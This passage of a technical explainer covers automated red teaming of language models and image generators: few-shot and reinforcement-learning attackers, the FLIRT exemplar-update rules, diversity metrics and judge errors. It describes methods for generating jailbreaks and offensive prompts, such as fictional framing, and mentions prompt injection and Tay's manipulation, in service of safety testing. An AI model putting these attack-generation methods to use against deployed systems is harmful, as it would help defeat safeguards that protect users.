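# In-context red teaming: generating new attacks from a ranked bank of examples

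## Automated red teaming and how it is measured

Red teaming a language model means searching for inputs that make it produce harmful or forbidden output. Developers do this before release so that they can fix the failures with further training or block them with a filter. In automated red teaming, a second language model, the attacker, writes the inputs, and the model being tested, the target, responds to them. Some developers train the attacker, which can take a lot of computing power. Others leave its weights unchanged, give it a few earlier attacks as examples, prompt it for a new one, and keep the new attack if it scores well.

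One argument for generating attacks automatically is that human testers miss failures. Microsoft prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse but had to take it down after hostile users found one the company had overlooked, and got Tay to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) open *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* with this example and argue that paying people to write tests limits both the number and the variety of failures found. Microsoft's red team later ran into the same limit. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that fully manual testing became impractical because there were more products to test and each could do more things.

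Another reason to automate red teaming is that developers now want attacks as training data. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that the company trained because human testers could not supply enough attacks, or sufficiently diverse ones, for this purpose. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working. On a set of scenarios that neither side had chosen, the attacker succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers.

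### The loop

Perez and colleagues set out the basic procedure in three steps. The attacker writes a test input x. The target produces an output y. A judge, which is a classifier or another model, scores the pair and decides whether y counts as a failure. The success rate is the share of attacks whose outputs the judge counts as failures.

This procedure doesn't need access to the target's weights, so it works on a model that outsiders can reach only through its public interface. It also works on targets that don't produce text. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an Amazon system, mainly attacked image generators and used two image classifiers as the judge. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, found studies that calculate the success rate with the same formula but judge the answers differently. Some use a much cruder judge than FLIRT's,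 searching the answer for stock phrases of refusal, while others ask a language model for a verdict.

Pipelines differ mostly in what they do with the scores. The simplest ones only count them. Others put high-scoring attacks back into the attacker's prompt or use the scores to train the attacker.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Putting attacks back into the prompt relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. The term became common with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gave GPT-3 as many worked examples as its prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100, and found that larger models gained more from them. An attacker's prompt lists a few earlier attacks, called exemplars here, and leaves the next line blank. Because the model has learned to continue text, it adds another attack to the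 list.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested what models learn from examples in a prompt. Replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones barely reduced performance across 12 models. The examples helped mainly by showing the format, the kind of text to expect and the range of possible answers. The tasks were classification and multiple choice, so applying these findings to attack writing is a guess, though a reasonable one. If they do apply, an attacker model shown five role-play prompts will mostly write more role-play prompts, and the choice of examples will determine much of the variety in the new attacks.

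The order of the examples also matters. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, showed that rearranging the same few examples could take a model from near the best published results down to random guessing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, later measured a smaller effect. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 2.0 percentage points when they shuffled a fixed set of examples, and 2.3 when they swapped the examples but held the order fixed. The choice of examples mattered 46% more than their order on tasks with free-form answers, which are closer to what an attacker does, but these were maths problems and the models were mostly small.

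Adding examples doesn't reliably reduce the effect of their order. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that as examples accumulate, order matters less on ordinary tasks but more on reasoning tasks. Because order matters, Mehrabi and colleagues define their exemplar list as ordered.

### Training the attacker instead

A reinforcement-learning attacker changes its weights. It writes an attack, receives a reward, usually the judge's score for the target's answer, and a training algorithm makes high-reward attacks more likely next time. With that reward alone the attacker may drift into gibberish that happens to score, or settle on a few successful attacks and repeat them with small changes, which is known as mode collapse. Most designs therefore subtract a penalty. In the notation of Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, training maximises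 the average of

R(y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R(y) is the score of the target's answer, π is the attacker in training and π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the one the attacker started from. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when both models assign the same probabilities to the text that comes next, and it grows as they part. The weight β sets the strength of the pull back towards the start. Raising it gives more varied attacks, but Hong and colleagues found that it also makes them much less effective, since the attacker then stays close to a model that may have been poor at red teaming to begin with.

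### Two goals under one name

Red teaming researchers pursue two goals and don't always say which. One is to provoke any unsafe output, however innocent the input. The other is jailbreaking, or getting a safety-trained model to comply with a request it should refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the difference in terms of an adversarial user, who tries to defeat the safeguards, and a benign user, who encounters harmful content by accident. They think the accidental case is probably worse, even when the content is identical, and note that most safety research assumes an adversarial user.

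The judge needs different information depending on the attacker's goal. If the goal is to elicit any unsafe output, such as an insult, the judge can often look at the output alone. A jailbreak begins with a forbidden request, which the attacker rewrites or wraps in something else, so the judge has to check the answer against the original request. The judge can't rely on tone, because a polite answer may contain what the target should have withheld, while a rude one may contain nothing useful.

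It also changes what the success rate counts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that jailbreaking papers usually report the share of *requests* that the target eventually grants, and that many papers allow more than one try per request. If a target grants a request 1% of the time, the probability that it will grant that request at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. That number of tries comes from a published comparison in which one method was allowed up to 392 sampled answers per request and the other was allowed one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but these rates don't show which method is better.

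Whether a model should refuse a given prompt also needs checking. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activity from a large jailbreak evaluation. They found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly fine.

### Measuring diversity

An attacker can reach a high success rate by repeatedly exploiting one vulnerability. Developers need to know about the others too, so most papers also report diversity, or how much the attacks differ from one another. Three general measures of diversity are in use, and they can give very different results, so a diversity figure means little without the name of its measure.

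The easiest measure of diversity to compute is the share of unique prompts, which is the number of distinct attacks divided by the total. Mehrabi and colleagues use it for their main results, although it detects only exact repetition.

Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording among attacks. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many of a sentence's words, or runs of consecutive words, also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU uses the other attacks as the reference text, so a high value means the attacks are repetitive. Many papers report 1 − Self-BLEU so that a higher score means more diversity. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) still uses 1 − Self-BLEU as its main diversity score, to allow comparison with earlier work, but it counts single words, whereas Hong and colleagues average over runs of two to five words. Single words overlap far more easily than five-word runs, so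 the two sets of scores are not on the same scale.

The third measure is meant to compare attacks by meaning. It uses a sentence encoder, a model trained to turn texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, and the average over all pairs of attacks is the mean pairwise distance. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) computes this average separately for each harmful behaviour and reports "attack diversity retention", the trained attacker's mean distance as a fraction of the untrained attacker's.

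An invented example shows how much the three can differ. An attacker produces four prompts, each 20 words long, that all ask for the same forbidden thing and use the same trick of presenting the request as part of a piece of fiction. The first prompt calls the fiction a novel, the second a film script, the third a stage play and the fourth a radio drama, and the rest of the wording changes to match.

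- All four strings differ, so the share of unique prompts is 100%.
- Say that any two prompts have 8 of their 20 words in common. Single-word Self-BLEU is then 0.4 and the diversity score 0.6, which looks respectable.
- Four prompts make six pairs. If their cosine similarities are 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90, the average is 0.92 and the mean pairwise distance only 0.08.

Only the last figure shows the repetition. A near-duplicate filter would not necessarily help, because Tava counts two attacks as near-duplicates only when their similarity exceeds 0.95, and none of the six pairs exceeds that threshold.

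In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o classified 248 attacks from one trained attacker using a list of 35 known tactics. It assigned 214 of the attacks (86.3%) to a single tactic, embedding the request in a detailed narrative.

Embedding distance can also overstate variety. If the four prompts had used the same fictional frame for four unrelated requests, the different subjects would have pushed the embeddings apart and the attacker would have looked inventive. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) makes the general objection that spread in embedding space need not mean variety in attack style or type of harm. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, partly addresses this by replacing the goal and names in each attack with placeholders before computing the embeddings, which leaves mostly the method of delivery.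 Superficial edits can still inflate the distances, so *AutoPI* uses the distances only to cross-check a count of distinct attack types. Other studies also sort attacks by strategy and report an effective number of strategies, though that number depends on who drew up the list of strategies.

### Errors in the judge

All of these numbers pass through the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the success rate. If the true rate is α, the judge will on average report

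TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real failures that it catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Take two targets that both fail half the time. On one, the judge catches 90% of failures and flags 30% of harmless answers, and it reports a success rate of 0.60. On the other it catches 76% and flags 16%, and reports 0.46. It is right about 80% of answers in both cases, so a check of overall accuracy would reveal nothing, yet one target looks noticeably safer.

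*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The labellers agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases, or 22%. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did little better than chance. Correcting for false alarms lowered the measured success rate of the Best-of-N attack the most. This attack tries slightly scrambled versions of a request, up to 10,000 times, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it.

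This test was hard because every harmless output in it had already fooled one judge. Newer judges can do much better on more ordinary material. In *RedDarwin* (2026), two human annotators agreed with a recent model judge on 95% and 96% of 100 sampled answers. But Tava's experiment, from November 2026, still relies on an older judge, the HarmBench classifier. It was one of the four that did so poorly, with an accuracy as low as 45% on one target's answers to undisguised requests.

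Judge errors also distort diversity figures, though this is easier to overlook. Hong and colleagues measure diversity only among attacks whose score passes a threshold. This is sensible, since a varied set of failed attacks is of little use, but it means the judge's scores determine which attacks are counted. The four fiction prompts in the earlier example had a mean distance of 0.08. If the judge wrongly passes a fifth prompt, on another subject and at a distance of 0.8 from each of them, the mean across all ten pairs rises to 0.37, more than four times the original figure.

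Perez and colleagues consider a judge's misses worse than its false alarms. People can recheck flagged outputs and discard the false alarms, but nobody rechecks the failures that the judge missed. If a judge cannot recognise some type of harm, the results omit every attack that provokes it. In a pipeline that picks its exemplars by score, those attacks also never reach the attacker's prompt, and the search moves away from them.

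## Perez et al. (2022): exemplars drawn from machine-written attacks

In February 2022 DeepMind released the first study to compare an attacker that learns from examples in its prompt with one trained by reinforcement learning, using the same target and the same judge. The target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher. Gopher had learned only to continue text. A hand-written introduction at the top of every conversation turned it into a chatbot by describing a respectful and polite assistant and giving a sample exchange. The success rates below are for a much easier target than current chatbots, which have had a great deal of safety training.

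Perez and colleagues looked for any offensive reply, not for jailbreaks. The judge was a smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, fine-tuned on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a 2021 collection of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. It estimated the probability that each reply was offensive, and a probability of 0.5 or above counted as a failure. Its classifications matched BAD's labels 84.5% of the time.

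Gopher was both the attacker and the target. Perez and colleagues see this as an advantage that developers have over outsiders, since a model used to attack itself is likely to generate questions about things it has learned. In one case, the attacker generated a question requesting a particular organisation's email address, which the target had memorised.

### Four ways to write the questions

The simplest method, zero-shot generation, gives the attacker no examples. Its prompt is a one-line title for a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and the attacker fills in the first item. The researchers cut each output at the first question mark, threw away outputs without one, and repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions. Most were small talk about work, school, family or hobbies. The target gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the 500,000 questions, or 3.7%.

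The other three methods all build on this pool. In stochastic few-shot generation, five questions from the pool fill the first five places in the list and the attacker writes the sixth. Every new question gets a fresh draw of five. The probability of drawing a question x is

p(x) ∝ exp(r(x, y) / T)

where r(x, y) is the judge's score for the target's reply y, and T is a temperature that sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. Perez and colleagues used T = 0.1. A question that scored 0.9 is then exp((0.9 − 0.4) / 0.1) = exp(5), or about 148 times, as likely to come up as one that scored 0.4. At T = 1 it would be only 1.6 times as likely.

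Such a strong preference is necessary because failures are rare. If 3.7% of the questions in a pool scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.1, drawing uniformly at random would put a failure in fewer than one of every 25 places in the prompt. Sampling with T = 1 would raise that share to about 8%, and T = 0.1 would raise it to about 99%. Real scores are more spread out, but at T = 0.1 the attacker still sees mostly questions that worked.

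A model wrote all of these exemplars. Humans contributed only the title line, and Perez and colleagues report that finding a title line for a new behaviour usually took a few minutes.

For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained the attacker on 90% of the same failures, about 16,600 questions, and kept the rest to check its progress. They went through the data only once because further passes would have made the attacker's questions less varied.

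The reinforcement-learning attacker starts from this fine-tuned model. Its reward is −log(1 − r), with a flat −3 for any output that lacks a question mark. The reward is 0.7 at a score of 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99, so the attacker keeps gaining by making the judge more certain, long after the question has counted as a success. A KL penalty pulls it back towards the fine-tuned model. The quantity that training minimises is

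α · (KL penalty) + (1 − α) · (reinforcement-learning loss)

and the researchers tried α = 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. This was expensive. Even with 80% of the layers frozen, they had to spread the training over 128 machines with Google's TPU chips. Few-shot generation only requires running the model.

### Few-shot prompting against training

Perez and colleagues compared the methods using 2,598 questions from each, to match the number of conversation-opening questions in BAD. They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, where a higher score means less diverse questions. They calculated it by finding each question's closest match among 1,000 others, so the scores are not on the same scale as Self-BLEU scores in other papers.

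| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Offensive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280B attacker, zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| 280B, few-shot, T = 0.1 | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| 280B, supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| 280B, reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| 280B, reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| 280B, reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
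| 7B attacker, zero-shot | 4.3% | 32.5 | 4.8% |
| 7B, few-shot, T = 1 | 5.4% | 33.1 | 6.8% |
| 7B, few-shot, T = 0.1 | 9.8% | 33.0 | 16.0% |
| 7B, few-shot, T = 0.01 | 11.4% | 32.8 | 24.2% |
| 7B, few-shot, T = 0.001 | 13.4% | 33.7 | 36.1% |
| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

Few-shot prompting and supervised fine-tuning are the most directly comparable methods because both use the same failures. Fine-tuning the attacker on thousands of these failures raised the success rate by 5.0 percentage points over zero-shot prompting, while showing it five at a time raised the rate by 4.0 points. Few-shot prompting also reduced diversity less, raising Self-BLEU (a measure of how similar the attacks are) by 2.0, compared with 7.5 for fine-tuning. These results give little reason to fine-tune, except as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

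Reinforcement learning was far more effective than either, but its results depended heavily on the weight of the penalty. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 cut the penalty's weight relative to the reward by about a third, from 0.67 to 0.43, and tripled the success rate. Most of the diversity was already gone at α = 0.35, where Self-BLEU had jumped from 51.8 to 79.3.

Three other measures ranked the 280B methods in the same order. One of them, the share of distinct three-word sequences, was 70.5% for zero-shot, 66.8% for few-shot and 23.3% for reinforcement learning under the weakest penalty. But all three count words, as Self-BLEU does, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether the questions differed in meaning.

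The choice of attacker depends on whether the developer is limited more by the number of questions it can generate or by their variety. The few-shot attacker would need to write about five and a half times as many questions as the most successful reinforcement-learning attacker to find as many failures. That is a small drawback when questions are easy to generate, and generating more of them does little for the reinforcement-learning attacker because its questions are so repetitive. In DeepMind's announcement, Perez and colleagues recommend using the methods together, with those that produce diverse questions for coverage and those that produce difficult ones to model what hostile users might do.

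### The "invisible" questions

Under the weakest penalty, 78% of the reinforcement-learning attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". These were slight rewordings of a question about what someone would do if nobody could see them.

The untrained attacker had already exposed this weakness. When Perez and colleagues looked for phrases that tended to appear in offensive replies, one of them was "invisibility", and the judge flagged 46.3% of the replies that contained it. For instance, when asked to choose a superpower, the chatbot picked invisibility and explained that it would be useful for spying on people. Reinforcement learning then concentrated the attacks on this subject, one of many that had drawn offensive replies.

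By the published figures, at least 48% of the successful questions contained this word. Only 22% of all the questions lacked it, so even if every one of those had worked, they would account for just 22 of the 42.3 percentage points. The true share is probably much higher. A developer who read only the success rate would think this attacker had found more than five times as many problems with the chatbot as the few-shot attacker had.

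At α = 0.3 the KL penalty was too weak to prevent this mode collapse. Newer attackers have the same problem. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes one that settled on a narrow set of framings, and Tava saw three training runs in a row lose over a third of their starting diversity. But the loss can be small. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter attacker before and after reinforcement learning. Training made it more successful, and its successful attacks were only slightly less diverse on average than the untrained model's.

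A small replication suggests that few-shot prompting can itself start the narrowing. In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) repeated all four methods against the chatbot BlenderBot, using GPT-2 Large (about 770 million parameters) as the attacker. Few-shot prompting raised the success rate from 1.67% to 14.7%, while Self-BLEU rose only from 37.0 to 39.5. They then trained two attackers with reinforcement learning, which reached success rates of 4.2% when starting from zero-shot failures and 68.9% when starting from few-shot failures. In the second case, 83% of the attacker's lines contained the same sexual word.

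That word was already frequent in the few-shot questions, which, by Self-BLEU, were almost as diverse as the zero-shot ones. Most of the success and most of the repetition seem to have come from the few-shot data, with training amplifying both.

### A smaller attacker and ruder questions

Perez and colleagues also tried a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher as the attacker, again with a pool of 500,000 zero-shot questions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the success rate from 5.4% to 13.4% and barely changed Self-BLEU.

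The size of the pool may have kept the attacker from repeating itself, even though nearly all the exemplars came from the very top. At T = 0.001, a lead of just 0.01 in the judge's score makes a question about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn. But with a zero-shot success rate of 4.3%, the pool held about 21,500 failures, perhaps enough for the top-scoring questions alone to supply plenty of different prompts.

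But the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%. Offensive questions tend to draw offensive replies, so they scored highest and filled the exemplar list, which led the attacker to write more of them. Self-BLEU does not detect this change in tone as long as the wording stays varied.

Developers learn less about how the chatbot treats ordinary users from failures that follow a rude question. Based on figures in the appendix for the 280B attacker, about 35% of the offensive questions generated with few-shot prompting got an offensive reply, compared with 5.6% of the inoffensive ones. Few-shot prompting added 4.0 percentage points to the success rate, 1.9 from offensive questions and 2.1 from inoffensive ones, so roughly half of the improvement came from asking ruder questions.

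Inoffensive questions from the few-shot attacker succeeded more often than those from the zero-shot attacker (5.6% against 3.2%), and those from the reinforcement learning attacker succeeded about 10% of the time. The paper attributes the 10% figure to the weakest penalty, but its underlying numbers produce that figure only for the strongest penalty.

All of this depends on how the judge rates the questions, and those ratings had to be corrected. At first, the judge rated the attacker's questions offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. The human provocateur always spoke first in BAD, so the judge had learned to associate the opening message with offence. Perez and colleagues added a "Hello" before each question so that it no longer came first, and the number of questions flagged fell by a factor of 3.5.

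*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tests more directly how much rudeness alone can do. One of its baselines has no attacker. It ranks an existing pool of questions by offensiveness and sends the top 20,000 to the target, here BlenderBot. On two pools of machine-written questions, this baseline did as well as few-shot prompting or better, with success rates of 7.8% against 7.4% and 41.5% against 33.4%. Few-shot prompting did clearly better on two pools of ordinary human conversation (13.1% against 4.8%, and 13.9% against 6.5%), which presumably contained fewer rude questions.

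The 7B few-shot attacker and the 280B reinforcement-learning attacker with the strongest penalty can't show much about which method is better, because there is no 7B attacker trained by reinforcement learning to compare. Their success rates are nearly equal, at 13.4% and 13.9%, and the 7B attacker's questions are much more varied, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7 against 51.8. But the 7B model's questions were more varied to begin with, so only part of that gap is due to the method. Over a third of the 7B attacker's questions were also offensive, compared with 13.5% of the 280B attacker's.

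### Against questions written by people

The human-written questions in BAD succeeded 11.7% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker with the strongest penalty succeeded slightly more often but was slightly more repetitive. The 280B few-shot attacker succeeded less often than people did but was more diverse, and the 7B attacker at the lowest temperature was both more successful and more diverse than people.

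People also asked offensive questions, which made up 35.6% of their total. Their inoffensive questions worked 4.8% of the time, slightly less often than those of the 280B few-shot attacker. Their overall lead over that attacker therefore came from provocation rather than subtler questions.

The comparison somewhat favors the few-shot method, because its exemplars came from Gopher's own failures, while the people who wrote the BAD questions were talking to other chatbots. A human team that could study Gopher's replies and adjust might have done better.

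The machine-written questions exposed failures that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 appear nowhere in BAD. Some of this must be due to volume, since half a million questions will cover more subjects than a few thousand conversations. The discoveries still helped the researchers trace one offensive joke to the training data, where it occurred 546 times and could be removed before the next model was trained.

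Perez and colleagues also used few-shot prompting with human-written examples when they wanted to test for something specific. To find groups that the chatbot discussed more offensively than others, they turned about 20 hostile questions from BAD into templates with a gap for the name of a group. They prompted the attacker with five of these at a time, chosen with equal probability rather than by score, to generate 100,000 new templates. The most effective templates drew offensive replies more than half the time. The researchers could choose the subject in advance by starting from human examples, but they found subjects they hadn't thought of in the machine-written pool.

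### A pool filled only once

The scoring rule requires the target's reply to every question in the pool before the method can generate its first few-shot question. Lee and colleagues consider this the method's main burden. With one of their million-question pools, testing 20,000 new few-shot questions takes 1.02 million calls to the target. Their own method uses a statistical model to predict which questions are worth trying, then swaps a few words in them. On that pool, it reached a success rate of 39.1% with 20,000 calls, compared with 7.4% for few-shot prompting. Its Self-BLEU was also slightly lower.

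The more basic problem is that the pool of exemplars never changes. A few-shot question that succeeds counts towards the results but is not added to the pool. The ten-thousandth prompt draws on the same questions as the first, so if the attacker generates a better kind of attack halfway through, later prompts can't use it as an example.

Stochastic few-shot can find successful examples only if its pool contains some, whatever the temperature. This mattered little with a chatbot that failed on 3.7% of harmless-looking questions, but with a well-defended target the pool might contain no failures. Suppose every score lies between 0.01 and 0.03. At T = 0.1, the highest-scoring question is only 1.2 times as likely to be drawn as the lowest, so the exemplars are close to a random sample. Lowering T to 0.001 would select the top scorers almost every time, but the replies to those questions would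 still be harmless, with only slightly higher scores from the judge. Mehrabi and colleagues, who use stochastic few-shot as the baseline for FLIRT, make the same objection.

Perez and colleagues argue that if none of the zero-shot questions provokes harm, that is evidence of low risk on the distribution of questions tested. This is a large qualification, because that distribution is whatever a language model writes under a single title line, and a hostile user has no reason to stay within it.

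## FLIRT: how the exemplar list is ranked and updated

FLIRT (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming) starts with a few human-written attacks and can update its exemplars each time a new attack works, whereas stochastic few-shot generation uses a fixed pool. Mehrabi and colleagues released it in 2023 and published it at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2024.

FLIRT's main targets were the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4 and four versions of it with increasingly strong safety measures, so the attacker writes short descriptions of pictures. An attack succeeds if the resulting picture is unsafe, meaning it might offend, threaten or distress a viewer.

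### One pass through the loop

The attacker is GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that simply continues text. Its prompt has five entries. The first is an instruction describing the kind of image prompt to write, which stays the same throughout the run. The other four are exemplars. Each pass has four steps:

1. The attacker writes a new prompt in the pattern of the four exemplars.
2. The target turns this prompt into an image.
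3. Two classifiers score the image. NudeNet looks for nudity and Q16 for inappropriate content in general. Each gives a probability, and the attack counts as a success if either exceeds 0.5.
4. If the attack succeeded, an update rule decides whether it enters the exemplar list and which exemplar it replaces. If the attack failed, the list normally stays as it was.

A run repeats this 1,000 times. Every prompt the attacker writes counts towards the success rate, whether or not it enters the list.

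The exemplar list starts with four seeds. Mehrabi and colleagues wrote three sets of seeds by hand, covering violence, sexual content, self-harm, hate and similar categories. One set describes each scene in detail and another describes similar scenes briefly, because the researchers had noticed that a hardened generator might not produce an unsafe image from a brief description but would from a detailed one. The third set uses new scenes to check whether the results hold for other seeds.

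Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*, object that FLIRT depends on exemplars engineered by people. People do have to write the seeds, but the seeds don't have to succeed as attacks. Mehrabi and colleagues also tried a seed set that produced no unsafe images, and two of their update rules still reached success rates above 40%.

Starting from seeds also reduces the number of prompts FLIRT has to generate. In Mehrabi and colleagues' comparison, both methods were evaluated on 1,000 prompts, but stochastic few-shot generation first needed another 1,000 zero-shot prompts to fill its pool. However, each FLIRT prompt may depend on the result of the previous one, so a single run can't test its prompts in parallel. Stochastic few-shot generation can write and test all its new prompts at once after filling its pool.

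Amazon later adapted FLIRT to work in rounds. Its technical report *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes a version that takes seed prompts from human evaluators, generates more prompts from them, and carries the successful ones into the next round. The report doesn't mention ranking the successful prompts. Amazon uses this version on multi-turn conversations, in several languages, and with images as well as text. The company also uses it to look for false refusals, where a model turns down a harmless request.

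### Four update rules

Mehrabi and colleagues tested four rules for updating the exemplar list. The rules differ most in what happens to the seeds, which, apart from the one-line instruction, are the only record of what the developer wanted to test.

First in, first out (FIFO) treats the list as a queue. Each successful prompt joins at the back, and the exemplar at the front drops out. After four successes, the four seeds are gone and the attacker imitates only its own prompts. Mehrabi and colleagues warn that the attacks may then drift from the original intent and succeed less often. For example, if the seeds describe violence but the first four successes all involve nudity, the attacker goes on to generate prompts aimed at nudity.

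Last in, first out (LIFO) treats the list as a stack. Each successful prompt replaces the one on top, so three of the four seeds stay in the attacker's prompt for the whole run. This preserves the original intent but also keeps the attacks close to the seeds. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran the four rules against chat models in *Be a Multitude to Itself*, LIFO's attacks were the least diverse by both Self-BLEU and embedding distance.

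FIFO and LIFO add any successful prompt to the list, whether it barely passed the threshold or both classifiers flagged it with high confidence.

The scoring rule compares the new prompt with all four exemplars and makes the swap that most improves the list's score, if any would. It can remove any exemplar, including all of the seeds. A seed stays on the list only while it helps the score, and none of the objectives in that score measures how close the list is to the original intent.

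Scoring-LIFO, like LIFO, can replace only the exemplar in the top place, so the other three seeds stay in the list. It makes the replacement only if doing so raises the list's score. Because a strong exemplar could hold the top place for hundreds of passes, Mehrabi and colleagues added a forced replacement. After four passes without a change, or five in their text experiments, the newest prompt takes the top place whatever its score. They don't specify whether this prompt must have succeeded. If it need not, a failed attack can become an exemplar, which none of the other rules allows.

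The choice of rule also affects how long a judge's mistake influences the exemplar list. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless image a very high score. Under FIFO, the prompt behind it drops out after four more successes, and under LIFO after one. Under the scoring rule, it may stay until the end of the run, because the rule favors high stored scores, including those that are too high, and doesn't test the exemplars again. A prompt can also stay because it once produced an unusually high-scoring image, since an image generator may produce quite different pictures from the same prompt.

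### How the scoring rule chooses

Call the current list X and its length m, which is 4 in these experiments. When a new prompt succeeds, the algorithm makes m copies of the list and puts the new prompt in a different place in each. It then has m + 1 candidates, including the current list, and calculates for each one

Score(X) = λ₁ · O₁(X) + λ₂ · O₂(X) + …

Each O is an objective with weight λ. The candidate with the highest score becomes the exemplar list for the next pass.

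Because the current list is always one of the candidates, the score never falls. But the algorithm considers only one swap at a time, so it can get stuck with four exemplars that no single swap improves, even if a better set is two swaps away. The attacker then receives the same prompt on every pass, and its attacks differ only because it picks words with some randomness.

The scoring rule puts the new prompt in the position of the exemplar it replaces and doesn't compare other orders, even though order can affect what the attacker writes. It could not rank those orders, because all three objectives give the same value however the exemplars are arranged.

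### Effectiveness

In the image experiments, the effectiveness of a list is the sum over its exemplars of

NudeNet(x) + Q16(x)

where both scores are for the image that the target generated from prompt x. Each exemplar can contribute up to 2. Adding the scores favours images that both classifiers flag, although an attack needs only one of them to count as a success. A violent picture with no nudity might get 0.95 from Q16 and 0.05 from NudeNet, for a total of 1.0. A picture that gets 0.7 from each has a total of 1.4 and would be the stronger exemplar, even though neither classifier is as sure about it. This may tilt the search towards nudity whatever the seeds were about.

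The definition of effectiveness is less clear for text. In the text experiments, the target was a language model and the judge was ToxiGen, a classifier that detects toxic language. Mehrabi and colleagues define effectiveness as the sum of ToxiGen's scores on the prompts, although they are testing whether the target's replies are toxic. This is probably a slip, because elsewhere they describe ToxiGen as scoring the generated text. They also write the image scores as functions of the prompt, then explain that they mean the image.

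Taken literally, though, the definition means the rule would rank the rudest of the questions that drew a toxic reply highest, and the attacker would drift towards offensive questions, as it did in Perez and colleagues' experiments. The effectiveness objective would then reward toxic prompts while a low-toxicity objective penalised them. Anyone repeating the text experiments should check the released code first.

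### Diversity

The diversity objective adds up

1 − sim(x, x′)

over every pair of exemplars in the list, where sim is the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings. With four exemplars there are six pairs.

Without this objective, the scoring rule allows copies of one prompt to fill the list. In a simplified example with a single judge and a maximum score of 1, the list holds exemplars A, B, C and D, with effectiveness scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. If the attacker repeats A word for word and the judge gives each copy the same score, the first copy replaces D, the second replaces C and the third replaces B. The list then holds four identical prompts, and no other list would score higher on effectiveness alone unless the attacker found a prompt that scores above 0.9.

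Now suppose that each pair of original exemplars has a similarity of 0.2 and so contributes 0.8 to diversity. The attacker writes a new prompt with an effectiveness of 0.85. Its similarity is 0.95 to A and 0.2 to each of the other original exemplars. The table gives the scores of all five candidate lists when effectiveness has a weight of 1 and diversity has a weight of 0, 0.25 or 0.5. The highest score in each column is in bold.

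| Candidate list | Effectiveness | Diversity | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight 0.25 | Score at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.90 | 4.80 | 2.90 | 4.10 | **5.30** |
| New prompt replaces A | 2.85 | 4.80 | 2.85 | 4.05 | 5.25 |
| New prompt replaces B | 2.95 | 4.05 | 2.95 | 3.96 | 4.98 |
| New prompt replaces C | 3.05 | 4.05 | 3.05 | 4.06 | 5.08 |
| New prompt replaces D | 3.25 | 4.05 | **3.25** | **4.26** | 5.28 |

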